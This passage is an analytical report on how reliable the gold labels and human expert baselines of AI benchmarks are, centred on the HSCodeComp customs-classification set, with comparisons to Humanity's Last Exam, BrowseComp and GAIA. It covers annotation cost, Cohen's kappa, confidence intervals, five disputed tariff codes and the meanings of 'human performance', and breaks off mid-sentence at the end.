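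### Two and a half minutes per product

The paper gives the cost of expert annotation as about $1.38 per product, at a rate of $34 an hour. This implies a working time of

1.38 / 34 × 60 ≈ 2.4 minutes.

In that time, an expert would have to read the web page, extract the features, search the rulings at least once, work through the rules and check the code. Someone who classifies clothing every day could do this for a T-shirt. The time seems short for an electronic gadget with several functions, especially if the expert has to search the rulings several times.

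The figure may leave a lot out. If it covers both experts, each had only about 1.2 minutes. If it covers one expert, the double annotation cost $2.76, not including the senior expert's time, the discarded products, any training and the later repeat. Lan and colleagues give the figure to compare experts with agents, which cost between $0.11 and $0.23 per product, so they may have meant the price of a single ordinary classification. In that case, we can learn little from it about how carefully the experts made the gold labels.

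Taken at face value, 2.4 minutes for each of 632 products comes to about 26 hours, or one hour per expert. Chen and colleagues needed more than 400 hours to check 1,005 questions for BrowseComp-Plus, or about 24 minutes per question. Their annotators also had to mark supporting passages and search for missing pages, but the tenfold difference in time per item is still large.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

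The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is raw agreement, the share of items they label the same way. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the rest, because two annotators who nearly always choose that label will usually agree, even without looking at the items.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

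κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

A is the raw agreement. C is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

As an invented example, suppose two classifiers sort 100 garments into knitted and woven:

| | Second classifier: knitted | Second classifier: woven | Total |
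|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier: knitted | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First classifier: woven | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 garments, so A is 0.90. Each of them calls 90% of the garments knitted, so by chance they would both say "knitted" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both say "woven" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. C is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Although they agree on 90% of the garments overall, they agree on only five of the fifteen that at least one of them called woven.

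Correcting for chance agreement makes little difference for full customs codes. HSCodeComp's gold labels include 352 different codes, 256 of which occur only once. Two people assigning codes at random in these proportions would agree on less than 3% of the products. With 98% raw agreement, as in the repeat, kappa is also about 0.98.

Chance agreement can matter a great deal for yes-or-no decisions. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues sampled ten items from each of their 14 student annotators, discussed them in a group channel and found over 80% agreement. They don't specify what the annotators had to agree on. If it was only whether a question passed or failed, the figure is weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because about 83% of the questions passed. Two annotators who passed questions at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time, so a raw agreement of 80% would give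 a kappa of only about 0.3. If they also had to mark the same passages, which two people would seldom do by chance, 80% is much stronger evidence.

In either case, the finished labels are probably better than the 80% suggests, because when the group found that an annotator had made a mistake, that person had to relabel all of their earlier items.

### One disagreement in 63 products

A fourth expert checked 10% of HSCodeComp's 632 products, or about 63, and disagreed with the gold label on 2% of them. That is one product, since one in 63 is 1.6% and two would be 3.2%.

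One case is very little to base a rate on. To see what it can support, let p be the rate at which this expert would disagree over a very large number of similar products. The chance of one disagreement or none in a random sample of 63 is

(1 − p)⁶³ + 63p(1 − p)⁶².

This probability falls to 2.5% when p is about 8.5%, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. The lower end, found in the same way from the chance of one or more disagreements, is about 0.04%. The repeat is therefore compatible with a disagreement rate from almost zero to about 8.5%, or up to 54 products in the whole set. Lan and colleagues take the repeat to confirm that their procedure is effective and consistent. It makes a very bad set of labels unlikely, but it can't distinguish an excellent set from a fairly good one.

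If the fourth expert had checked all 632 products and still disagreed on 2%, the interval would have narrowed to roughly 1% to 3.5%. Checking the other 569 at $1.38 each would have cost about $785, or somewhat more at a senior expert's rate.

The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the fourth expert worked without seeing the existing labels, which the word "re-annotated" suggests but doesn't guarantee. A person asked to confirm a reasonable code will disagree with it less often than one who chooses a code from scratch. Lan and colleagues don't say who was right about the one disputed product or whether they changed its label.

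### How experts can agree on a wrong code

Even a perfect repeat could not uncover mistakes that the experts share, such as any caused by their common paraphrase of the six rules. In an invented example, the paraphrase leads to the wrong code for 5% of products, and each expert also slips on 1% of products. Double annotation removes nearly all the slips but none of the shared errors. A fourth expert who follows the same paraphrased rules then disagrees with about 1% of the labels, all because of new slips, while the 5% that are wrong count as agreement. Kappa would not reveal these shared errors, because it corrects only for agreement by chance.

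Shared training has the same effect as shared rules. Classifiers trained by the same senior colleague may all have learned to classify silicone phone cases, for example, in the same way. Their agreement is not evidence that this classification is correct, though it may be.

To find errors of this kind, the makers would need someone who works from the official text and has no connection with the panel. They could, for example, give a sample of products to licensed American customs brokers, or ask US customs for binding rulings on a few dozen. Rulings would be slower, but they would test the labels against decisions the importer has to follow.

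### What discarding does to the rest

The fourth expert drew the 10% sample from the finished set, after the products with the hardest disagreements had been removed, which can lower the measured disagreement rate. In a hypothetical example, the pairs disagree on 200 of 1,000 products, and the senior expert settles 150 and discards 50. The fourth expert then disagrees with 2% of the remaining 950 labels, which is 19 products. If the fourth expert would also have disagreed with the senior expert's best guess on half of the 50 discarded products, the rate for the original 1,000 would be (19 + 25) / 1,000 = 4.4%, more than twice the published figure.

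The missing count matters because the difference would be negligible with 5 discards instead of 50. Lan and colleagues point out that they did not enrich the set with tricky or dispute-prone items, and that their sampling follows the marketplace's sales. But discarding products over disagreements leaves fewer dispute-prone items in the set. A customs broker can't drop a product because two colleagues disagree about it. The goods need a code before they can enter the country, so someone has to choose one and defend it if customs objects.

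The benchmark's makers could keep the discarded products in a separate file, with both proposed codes and the reasons for each. Readers could then see how much of the real work the benchmark leaves out, and experts could later try to settle the unresolved cases.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Outsiders have checked the labels of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) unusually thoroughly. The benchmark has 2,500 very hard questions collected from specialists in many fields. It tests expert knowledge and reasoning rather than search, but it shows what can happen to labels that experts supply and other experts review.

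The organizers accepted a question only if leading models failed it. As with BrowseComp, this does nothing to keep out wrong answer keys. Human reviewers then looked at the questions, but they did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than about five minutes. Five minutes is often too short to find a mistake in a question that is supposed to be at the limit of a specialist's knowledge.

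FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agent on the biology and chemistry questions. In 2025 it compared the answers with published research, using human reviewers and AI analysis. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it found that about 29% of these questions had incorrect or misleading answers. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

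Phan and colleagues responded with their own checks in a revised version of their paper. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers across the whole benchmark and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They argue that auditing such specialized questions requires several reviewers, because one may know of a result that the others have missed. When they counted a question as faulty if even one reviewer disagreed with the answer, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

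This explanation accounts well for most of the difference, and it shows how strongly an error rate depends on the rule for settling disagreements. It is a weaker defense of the benchmark, because nearly one in five answers in these fields is in dispute by the organizers' own stricter count. FutureHouse's standard also has a weakness, because published papers can be wrong or out of date, and a specialist may have written a question from laboratory experience that never reached a journal.

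HLE's organizers had already run a bug bounty, inviting people to report faulty questions, and they announced HLE-Rolling, a version to be updated as corrections come in. The most extensive correction so far is *HLE-Verified* (2026), for which a separate group, Zhai, Wang and colleagues, reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written explanation separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and an internal expert reviewed all the evidence. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. In the second stage, two teams independently proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, and an internal expert chose or combined their proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in the release, labelled "uncertain", each with a note explaining the doubt and the kind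 of specialist who might resolve it.

Many of the revisions to the other 1,832 questions changed only the explanation, which isn't used in scoring, so not all of these questions had wrong answers. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had changes to their wording or answer. With the revised text-only questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by 7.78 points overall and by 29.94 points on the questions with such changes. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up 7.78 / 29.94 = 26% of the total. The same calculation for the six other models with published scores gives between 24% and 29%.

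One of the corrected answers concerns a technique for speeding up language models, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts a proposal if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was "less than 1", because the two roles run different calculations on the hardware, which can produce small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is the mathematical result. The mathematical reading is more natural, but someone who took the question to be about real machines could still defend the original answer, so the revision was partly a choice between interpretations.

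Whether checkers can settle if an answer is correct depends partly on the subject. Among the questions that failed the first stage, reviewers judged 36.8% of the mathematics answers and 38.2% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left between two thirds and three quarters of the answers undecided, partly because Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in fields where they thought a correct answer could be reliably established. Customs classification falls somewhere in between, because it has a written rulebook that still leaves phrases such as "essential character" open to interpretation.

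HLE-Verified's makers have some stake in the results of their audit. They work at Alibaba, like the makers of HSCodeComp, and some belong to the team that develops the company's Qwen models, which they test on the corrected questions. The internal experts could also use the models' answers as evidence. If several models give the same answer, a reviewer may be more willing to change the answer key to match it, which would raise those models' scores.

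### Audits of search benchmarks

Search benchmarks have had less scrutiny, but two groups have looked closely at BrowseComp. Chen and colleagues found faulty questions while collecting evidence for BrowseComp-Plus. The answer to one was supposed to be a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were different people with the same name. They also removed 13 questions with ambiguous or multiple answers. One of these required the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum, but the forum credited three usernames. They removed another 42 questions that depended on distances in Google Maps, which is a problem for a fixed collection of documents but doesn't suggest that the labels were wrong.

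Zhao and colleagues sampled 200 of the remaining questions and found 10 faulty (5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 9%), even though each question had passed a human check of about 24 minutes. After the model's condition-by-condition check, they reviewed a question by hand if the model had found the labeled answer but could not confirm one of the conditions, or if two or more different answers satisfied every condition.

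The model checks were fairly reliable. People agreed with 114 of the 118 GPT-5-mini judgments they reviewed on single conditions, and with 142 of 148 from Gemini-3-flash. Zhao and colleagues then repaired the faulty items instead of dropping them. They reworded the question about *The Little Mermaid* so that the medal belonged to someone who shared the writer's name, and they added the missing teams to the answer key of the esports question.

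But the method may miss the worst errors. If the labeled answer is simply wrong, a competent model may never produce it, and the method can then not check that answer's conditions. The accuracy figures imply that GPT-5-mini found the labeled answer in at least one of four attempts for only about 61% of the 200 questions. More attempts would raise this share, but they would not help with labels so wrong that the model never produces them. The method can still catch some of these if several rival answers pass every check, but a single better answer would not trigger a review.

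A wrong label is most likely to be found where a model and the label disagree, so someone has to read the models' failures, although this is slow. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of browsing questions about Korea, checked all 300 questions in its verified part by hand for natural wording, a unique answer and an answer that would not change over time. It also labeled the cause of each model failure by hand.

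An even stronger check is to have people answer the questions without knowing the labels. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a set of 335 questions, annotators who had not helped write them tried to solve questions using only web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 31% of the questions they tried from this set and 30% of those they tried from BrowseComp. Reaching the labeled answer independently is good evidence for the label, but the failed attempts on the other 70% or so give no evidence either way.

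HSCodeComp does better in this respect, because an expert can nearly always produce some code in reasonable time, and two experts attempted every product. An outside audit would be harder because the released dataset lacks the web pages and images. An auditor who disagreed with a gold label could not tell whether the experts had made a mistake or seen something in a photograph.

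## Gold labels that can be disputed: five customs examples

Lan and colleagues show several HSCodeComp products in the appendices to their paper, each with its gold label, an answer from a model or agent, and their reason for preferring the label. A reader can check these labels against the wording of the US tariff and past customs rulings. The results of such checks differ widely across five of the products: a bracelet for diabetics, a GPS dog collar, a kitchen knife, a pack of stickers and a pack of disposable gloves.

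The tariff's headings and legal notes have the most authority. A label is supported if they lead to it on the facts in the seller's record, and contradicted if they rule it out. The record is insufficient if the code depends on a fact that the seller left out or stated inconsistently. Rulings show how officials read a note, but each one binds customs only for the goods it describes.

| Product | Gold label | Rival answer | Result |
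|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone bracelet for diabetics | 3926.90.9989, other articles of plastics | 7117.90.7500, imitation jewelry of plastics | Label contradicted |
| GPS dog collar | 8526.91.0040, under radar and radio navigation | 8543.70.9860, under electrical machines not covered elsewhere | Label supported |
| Kitchen knife with "imitation wood" handle | 8211.92.9030, kitchen and butcher knives, other handles | 8211.92.2000, kitchen and butcher knives, rubber or plastic handles | Record insufficient |
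| PVC stickers | 3919.10.2055, self-adhesive plastics in narrow rolls | 4911.91.4040, printed pictures and designs | Record insufficient |
| Disposable gloves | 3926.20.1020, plastic gloves | 4015.19.1010, rubber gloves | Record insufficient |

Lan and colleagues chose these five products to illustrate how agents fail, so in every case at least one model or agent had given a different code from the experts. Wrong labels are much more likely in such a selection than in a random sample of the 632 products, so the one contradicted label in five should not be read as the benchmark's error rate.

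### A bracelet that customs treats as jewelry

The bracelet costs $1.71. Its title describes it as a "Type 2 diabetic" bracelet and a medical warning bracelet, but the marketplace categorizes it as fashion jewelry. The seller lists the material as silicone, the style as "trendy" and the function as "none".

The gold label for the bracelet, 3926.90.9989, covers plastic articles that have no more specific place in the tariff. The agent instead chose the code for imitation jewelry of plastics worth more than 20 cents a dozen, having calculated that a dozen of these bracelets would cost $20.52. Lan and colleagues count this as a wrongly applied rule. They argue that the words "TYPE 2 DIABETIC" make the bracelet a medical alert device, that its function overrides its form, and that such an article is "legally excluded" from the jewelry chapter, but they don't name a tariff note that excludes it.

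The relevant exclusion works in the opposite direction, because a note to Chapter 39, the plastics chapter, removes imitation jewelry of heading 7117 from that chapter. A classifier therefore has to decide whether the bracelet is jewelry before considering the plastics heading. The notes to Chapter 71 define imitation jewelry as small objects of personal adornment without pearls, precious stones or any significant amount of precious metal, and list bracelets as an example.

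The agent cited a close precedent, ruling H015873, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Classification of a Medical ID Band/Bracelet, Item Number 407238* (2006). The printed date must be a mistake, since the ruling answers a letter from July 2007. The item was a blue silicone bracelet with a metal clasp, sold by a pharmacy chain with removable bands that read "Diabetic", "Asthmatic" or similar. Officials accepted that a bracelet designed solely for function, like an identification badge, would not be jewelry. But they classified this one as imitation jewelry, under the same eight digits as the agent's answer, because it came in bright colors, looked like other silicone bracelets and gave no obvious sign of a medical condition when worn without the bands.

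HSCodeComp's bracelet seems to have its warning on the band itself, so someone could argue that it is more functional than the pharmacy's. A later ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Modification of NY G82337; Classification of Certain Medical Alert Bracelets* (2016), largely defeats that argument. In it, officials considered the objection that medical alert bracelets are utilitarian and not for adornment, which is essentially Lan and colleagues' reason for the gold label. They replied that the note names bracelets, so they did not need to consider how useful the bracelets were. The bracelets in that ruling were made of nylon and neoprene, but the officials based their reply on the definition of jewelry, not on the material.

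The agent's other two citations, both 2010 rulings by U.S. Customs and Border Protection, were also sound. N127618, *The tariff classification of silicone wristband from China*, gave a novelty wristband the same ten-digit code that the agent chose. N121391, *The tariff classification of silicone wristband bracelets from China*, classified silicone wristbands as imitation jewelry.

Customs doesn't treat every silicone band as jewelry. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Internal Advice 10/026; classification of shaped silicone bands* (2011) classifies a group of shaped bands under 3926.90.99, the first eight digits of the gold label. The agency's *Reconsideration of Headquarters Ruling Letter H186959* (2014) divides an importer's bands between that code and imitation jewelry. In *Aero Rubber Co. v. United States* (Kelly, 2019), a US trade court case, customs also classified the bands under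 3926.90.99, but they were larger than wrist size. The gold label would therefore be a reasonable code for a silicone band that isn't a bracelet, but this product is listed as a bracelet in its title, its marketplace category and the seller's "item type" field.

Lan and colleagues rely on "essential character", but the official Rule 3 applies that test only to mixtures, composite goods and retail sets that still fit two or more headings. The bracelet is silicone throughout, as far as the record shows, and the note to Chapter 39 has already ruled out the plastics heading. The experts' looser paraphrase of Rule 3 lets the "function, or use" of any goods determine their essential character, which may be how the bracelet got its label. Two experts using this paraphrase could easily have made the same mistake independently.

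The words on the bracelet raise another problem for the gold label. USITC's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States* (2015) contains a note to Section VII, the section for plastics and rubber, that moves most printed plastic articles to Chapter 49 if the printing is more than incidental to their main use. If the warning is printed and defines the product, as Lan and colleagues argue, this note would also take the bracelet out of the plastics chapter. *Words Matter in HS Classification* (2019), a post on a customs law blog, reports that the importer of the oversized bands made a similar argument in court. The bands hold together items such as brochures, aircraft parts and restaurant menus, and the importer maintained that the writing on them made them printed matter.

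Under the reading of the notes that customs has used since at least 2016, the bracelet's gold label is wrong and the agent's answer is right. The experts seldom found a related ruling, but one existed for this product, and the agent found it. The experts may have missed it, or read it and decided that it didn't apply.

### A dog collar with the wrong explanation

Lan and colleagues use the collar to illustrate why SmolAgents scored three points lower with the experts' paraphrase of the rules than without it. They describe the collar in one sentence, as a GPS-enabled dog fence device that triggers alerts when a pet crosses a virtual boundary.

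Their summary of the two runs contradicts their analysis. In the summary, the agent chose 8526.91.0040, the gold label, without the paraphrase and 8543.70.9860 with it. In the analysis, the agent chose heading 8543 without the paraphrase and heading 8526 with it, because the collar contains a GPS receiver. The analysis then calls 8543 correct because the collar is for containing and training a pet, not for navigation.

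At least one of these accounts is wrong. If the analysis didn't swap the runs, the agent with the paraphrase matched the gold label, and the example shows the paraphrase helping. The three-point drop doesn't depend on this one product, but the collar example can't be used to explain the drop until someone checks the original runs.

The analysis also includes an argument against the benchmark's own label, but the label is the better classification. Heading 8526 covers radar, radio navigational aid apparatus and radio remote controls. Heading 8543 covers electrical machines with individual functions that are "not specified or included elsewhere in this Chapter", so a classifier can use it only after ruling out the other headings in Chapter 85. The collar needs satellite radio signals to locate the dog and detect a virtual boundary, so "radio navigational aid" is a fair description of it.

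Someone could object that this GPS receiver sets off an alarm rather than helping a person find their way. Even so, heading 8531, which covers electric sound and visual signaling apparatus, would have to be ruled out before 8543 could apply. The case for 8543 would be stronger if the collar corrected the dog with a vibration or an electric shock, which neither of the other headings clearly covers, but the description mentions only alerts.

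Lan and colleagues report that in one run the agent cited a ruling on GPS pet locators, N006896, as its reason for choosing 8526, but they don't reproduce the ruling. If customs did put pet locators under 8526, the ruling would further support the gold label. Without it, the wording of the two headings is enough to prefer 8526 on the facts given, although a fuller description of the collar could change the answer.

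### A knife that depends on its handle

The knife's title describes it as a stainless steel kitchen knife for chopping bone, suitable for butchers, with an "imitation wood handle". GPT-5 without tools answered 8211.92.2000. GPT-5 as an agent answered 8211.92.9030, the gold label.

Lan and colleagues present this as a success for the agent. They say GPT-5 without tools treated the product as an ordinary kitchen or butcher knife, while the agent compared the codes and identified a knife for cutting bone as more specialized. They describe the gold code as "other knives with fixed blades".

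The tariff divides kitchen and butcher knives by the material of the handle, not by whether they are for bone or bread. HTS Hub's *NOW FOR USA HTS Harmonized Tariff Schedule* (2026), a reproduction of the current schedule, lists code 8211.92.2000 for kitchen and butcher knives with rubber or plastic handles. The tariff-data site Base (2026) shows that 8211.92.9030 also covers kitchen and butcher knives, but under a line for knives that don't fit the earlier ones.

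The agent did consider the handle. In Lan and colleagues' summary, it reasoned that imitation wood is not rubber or plastic. This is doubtful, since imitation wood is often plastic made to look like wood. If this handle is plastic, the correct code is 8211.92.2000, which the model without tools gave, and the benchmark scored both it and the agent incorrectly. But sellers' descriptions are loose, and the gold label could be right if the handle is cheap wood stained to look like a better kind, or wood treated with resin.

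GPT-5's code and the gold label differ at the seventh digit, so they carry different duty rates. Lan and colleagues nevertheless call the mistake an error in the "statistical suffix", meaning the last two digits, which don't affect the duty. The ordinary duty is 0.8 cents per knife plus 4.6% of its value under the code for plastic handles, and 0.4 cents plus 6.1% under the gold label. For a $10 knife, that is 46.8 cents or 61.4 cents.

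The appendix gives only the knife's name, item number and marketplace category, so the seller may have stated the handle material in a field that isn't printed there. Anyone with the released dataset could look the item up. If the handle is listed as plastic, the label is wrong. The published description alone is not enough to settle the answer, although it slightly supports GPT-5's.

### Stickers with no sign of a roll

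The stickers are made of PVC, a plastic, and are used to decorate diaries and scrapbooks. They cost $0.77 and come in packs of 10, 30 or 60. Their gold label is 3919.10.2055. Heading 3919 covers self-adhesive sheets, film, tape and other flat shapes of plastics, "whether or not in rolls", and subheading 3919.10 covers those in rolls no more than 20 centimeters wide.

The agent classified the stickers as printed pictures, 4911.91.4040. It reasoned that people buy decorative stickers for the picture and that heading 3919 is for labels whose printing is merely incidental. Lan and colleagues argue that the printing is also incidental here, and that the essential character of the stickers is a self-adhesive sheet in a roll. They attribute the agent's error to marketing words in the title, such as "Aesthetic".

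The dispute over whether the stickers' printing is incidental matters only if the stickers fall outside heading 3919. The note to Section VII that sends printed plastic articles to Chapter 49 makes an exception for goods of headings 3918 and 3919, and USITC's *Section VII*, part of the current schedule, still includes that exception. Stickers that are goods of heading 3919 therefore stay there even if the picture is the only reason to buy them.

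A flat PVC sticker with glue on the back fits the wording of heading 3919 well, which weakens the agent's reasoning but not necessarily its answer. The agent cited four rulings (N300171, N262652, N273080 and N301146) and said that customs had classified decorative stickers under 4911.91.4040 in all of them, and that three covered PVC stickers. Lan and colleagues print this list without comment. An agent's one-line summary is weak evidence of what a ruling contains, although this benchmark's bracelet agent cited its rulings accurately. The sticker agent also described some of the stickers as three-dimensional, and customs may not have regarded those as flat shapes. If the summaries are accurate and cover flat stickers too, officials read heading 3919 more narrowly than its wording suggests, and the agent's code may be right.

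Even if heading 3919 is correct, the gold label is correct only if the stickers come in a roll, and the record doesn't mention one. It lists quantities in pieces and describes the shape as "malformed", which probably means irregular. The package measures 20 by 15 by 3 centimeters and could hold a small roll or a stack of loose stickers. The experts saw the product's web page, so a photograph may have shown them a roll. If the stickers don't come in a roll, the gold label would be wrong, and they would belong in a different subheading of 3919 or in Chapter 49.

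### Gloves made of two materials at once

The gloves' title contains both "Pink Nitrile Gloves" and "Disposable Latex Powder Free". The model number is "Nitrile Disposable Gloves", but the material field is "PVC". Nitrile is a synthetic rubber, so nitrile gloves belong in Chapter 40, while PVC gloves belong in Chapter 39 with plastics.

The experts relied on the material field and chose 3926.20.1020, for seamless disposable plastic gloves. The agent relied on the title and chose 4015.19.1010, for rubber ones, but added that the gloves would go under 3926.20 if they were really PVC. Lan and colleagues say the agent lacked domain knowledge, because an expert would know that a specific material attribute is more reliable than a title written to attract buyers.

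This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't establish what these gloves are made of. The seller wrote "nitrile" in two places, including a product attribute, and may have picked "PVC" carelessly from a menu. The agent correctly identified nitrile as a rubber and PVC as a plastic, and the chapter each belongs to, but it had no way to decide which of the seller's statements was true. The two rulings it cited on nitrile gloves, H86590 and D83273, can't establish whether this pair is nitrile either.

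The agent's answer, 4015.19.1010, was wrong whatever the gloves are made of, because that code is no longer valid. The tariff extract that Lan and colleagues print alongside the answer lists disposable rubber gloves under 4015.19.1110. An agent that answered 4015.19.1110 would also have scored zero, though it might have been right.

Lan and colleagues don't apply their rule of thumb consistently. For the gloves, they trust an attribute over the title. For the bracelet, they trust the words "TYPE 2 DIABETIC" in the title over attributes that describe a fashion item with no function. For the polyester T-shirt, they disregard the attribute "broadcloth". Each choice may be defensible, but an agent has no stated rule for deciding which part of a contradictory record to believe.

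The benchmark's makers may already be able to settle such cases with the features that the experts extracted from each web page. If the makers published those features beside the labels, readers could see whether the experts had found a plastic handle, a roll of stickers or a clear statement that the gloves were PVC. Readers could then distinguish mistakes in applying the tariff from cases where a fact never reached the agent.

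## The expert baseline: who is tested and under what conditions

An expert baseline is the score of qualified people who answer a benchmark's items under stated conditions. Lan and colleagues (2026) report an expert score of 95.0% on HSCodeComp but do not state the conditions. Their paper gives no number of participants, sample of products, time limit or list of permitted tools. Nobody outside the project can therefore repeat the expert test to check the score, whereas anyone with the dataset can run a text-only agent on it and compare the result with the published one.

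### Where the 95.0% could come from

The figure appears in the paper's abstract, introduction, opening chart, results and conclusion, each time without an explanation of how it was obtained. In the 2025 version, Lan and colleagues attribute it to "experienced human experts" but don't describe a test there either. When they revised the paper, they added the number of annotators, their average experience and the cost of labeling a product, but nothing about the baseline.

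The released material doesn't document how the experts' score was measured. Lan and colleagues list 95.0% for human experts on the dataset's web page, but the files contain only the products with their gold labels and a script for testing language models, not the experts' answers. The project's code page, Alibaba International Digital Commerce's *Marco DeepResearch* (2025), repeats the 95.0% and thanks the tariff experts for their annotation, but doesn't mention a test. It also compares the 95.0% with the 65.0% scored by a newer agent from the company, which narrows the reported gap from 48 points to 30.

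The 95.0% can't come from one pass through all 632 products, because 600 correct answers would give 94.9% and 601 would give 95.1%. It also can't come from the fourth expert's recheck of about 63 products, because 60 correct would give 95.2% and the reported disagreement was only 2%. Lan and colleagues tested the commercial agents on a subset of 49 products, but 95.0% doesn't match that subset either, since 46 correct would give 93.9% and 47 would give 95.9%.

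One explanation that does fit is that they compared the original annotators' codes with the final gold labels. Where a pair agreed, both annotators would count as right. Where they disagreed and the senior expert chose one of the two codes, one annotator would count as right and the other as wrong. If the pairs disagreed on a share d of the products, the average annotator's score would be

1 − d/2.

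A score of 95.0% then means that d is 10%, or 63 of the 632 products, which is a believable rate for this kind of work. But the score would measure agreement between annotators, because the people tested had also written the answer key. Two annotators who chose the same wrong code would both get credit for it.

The dataset's web page also reports inter-annotator agreement above 98%. This can't describe the same pairs, since a disagreement rate below 2% would put the average annotator above 99%. It more likely refers to the recheck, which found agreement on 62 of 63 products (98.4%).

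The 95.0% could also come from a separate test on a sample, such as 19 correct answers out of 20 or 190 out of 200. The smaller sample would be much weaker evidence, because the usual 95% confidence interval for 19 out of 20 runs from about 75% to almost 100%.

Finally, the 95.0% figure may be an estimate, such as the accuracy the company expects from its classifiers. The 2025 version gives it as "95%" in one place, so the final zero may be there only to match the decimal place in the agent's 46.8%. Lan and colleagues could clarify this, but until they do, it is risky to treat 95.0% as the score a customs broker from outside the project would get.

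### Four meanings of "human performance"

These explanations differ because people use "human performance" to mean at least four things: agreement between annotators, the score of people who helped build the benchmark, the score of experts who did not help build it, and the standard a profession requires.

Agreement between annotators is evidence that their labels are consistent, but it isn't a test score, because it compares their answers with each other rather than with an independent key. Even excellent specialists can disagree often if a question allows several reasonable answers.

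People who helped build a benchmark can take a real test with marked answers, but they know the format and may share habits with those who wrote the labels. For example, a member of HSCodeComp's panel, using the panel's paraphrase of the tariff rules, might well classify the silicone bracelet for diabetics as a plastic article and match the gold label, while a broker who followed the customs rulings would classify it as imitation jewelry and be marked wrong.

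A fresh expert has the same qualifications as the benchmark's builders but took no part in building it. Most readers probably imagine a fresh expert when they see a bar marked "human expert" on a chart. Fresh experts will often score lower than builders, partly because they make mistakes and partly because they don't know the conventions behind the labels.

Laws, regulators or employers set the standard a profession requires, so it need not be a measured score. In the United States, customs brokers need 75% to pass their licensing exam, and importers have a legal duty to use "reasonable care" when they classify goods. Neither standard can be converted into an accuracy on HSCodeComp, because the exam has its own questions and an importer in doubt can ask the supplier what the knife handle is made of or request a binding ruling.

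These distinctions matter in customs work because it is difficult. Grainger's survey of the field, *Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies* (2024), reports that finding the correct code has a reputation for being difficult despite strict rules, and is usually thought to require expert training. A claim about "human experts" therefore covers a wide range of people, from someone who has just finished that training to a specialist with twenty years in textiles.

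### What a reader needs to know

To interpret a baseline, a reader needs to know who took the test, which items they answered, how long they had, what they could consult, how they were paid and whether they had any connection with the gold labels. Each of these can change the score even if the participants' skill stays the same.

HSCodeComp's annotators had the product's web page, while the agents received a record taken from it. If the baseline experts worked the same way, they had information that the agents lacked. When Lan and colleagues added product photographs to the text, GPT-5's score in SmolAgents rose from 42.72% to 46.83%. The photographs could show that a "knife" was a handle without a blade, or that a handbag was made of beads rather than plastic sheeting.

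More access doesn't always help an agent. Adding a tool for opening web pages slightly lowered the same text-only agent's score, to 42.09%, which Lan and colleagues attribute to clutter in those pages. An experienced human classifier knows where to look on a page and can ignore most of the clutter. A fair comparison would still give the agent and the expert the same material, because otherwise the gap in scores reflects differences in both skill and information.

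Time and pay affect how carefully people work. Lan and colleagues paid their annotators about $34.60 an hour, which gave them no direct reason to rush but didn't reward correct answers. A fixed fee per item encourages speed, and a bonus for each correct answer encourages care. A tired annotator may also stop checking the chapter notes. An agent's effort varies too, but its makers can set a step limit and publish it.

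Participants can benefit from an easily overlooked connection with the gold labels even if they haven't seen the answers. It can be enough to have written similar questions, attended the same training session or learned which details the benchmark's makers consider important.

### Builders who took the test

For BrowseComp's human baseline, Wei and colleagues gave the questions to the people who had written them, but nobody answered their own. Participants could search the web but could not use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and they could give up after two hours.

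The human testers attempted 1,255 questions. They gave up on 888 (71%) and answered the other 367, and 317 of those answers matched the gold label. The "human score" could therefore be the share of questions for which they found an answer that satisfied them (29.2%), the share of those answers that matched the label (86.4%), or the share of all questions for which they gave the labeled answer (25.3%). The last is the figure to compare with an agent's accuracy.

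Some of the 50 answers that didn't match the label may be correct, since later audits found BrowseComp questions with false clues or more than one valid answer. But counting all 50 as correct would raise the human score only to 29.2%, so the share of people who gave up affects the score much more than any label errors do.

The BrowseComp baseline therefore largely measures what people can find within two hours. The participants were not professional investigators, and a longer limit or a large reward would probably have raised their score. The writers of the questions also wanted them to be too hard for another person to solve within ten minutes. A second person tried some of the questions, and writers whose questions proved too easy had to revise them. OpenAI's own research agent got about half the questions right in the original paper, so the human score was not an upper limit for machines.

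Being part of the BrowseComp project doesn't seem to have helped its participants much. The annotators for *LiveBrowseComp*, who had not written BrowseComp's questions, solved 30% of the ones they tried under a similar time rule. This comparison is a useful check that other benchmarks lack, although the two groups answered different samples of questions.

GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, has a much higher human score. In *GAIA* (2023), Mialon and colleagues had one person write each question and its answer, then had two new annotators answer it independently. If their answers didn't match the original, the team looked for the cause, keeping the question if an annotator had made a mistake and repairing or removing it if the question was flawed.

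The published human score of 92% is the share of valid questions that the new annotators answered correctly. The scores for the three difficulty levels were 94%, 92% and 87%. The same procedure also tests the questions, which affects the human score.

The results for the unrevised questions show how large the effect is. Both new annotators matched the writer's answer on 55% of them, one did on 27%, and neither did on 18%. The annotators therefore gave the writer's answer

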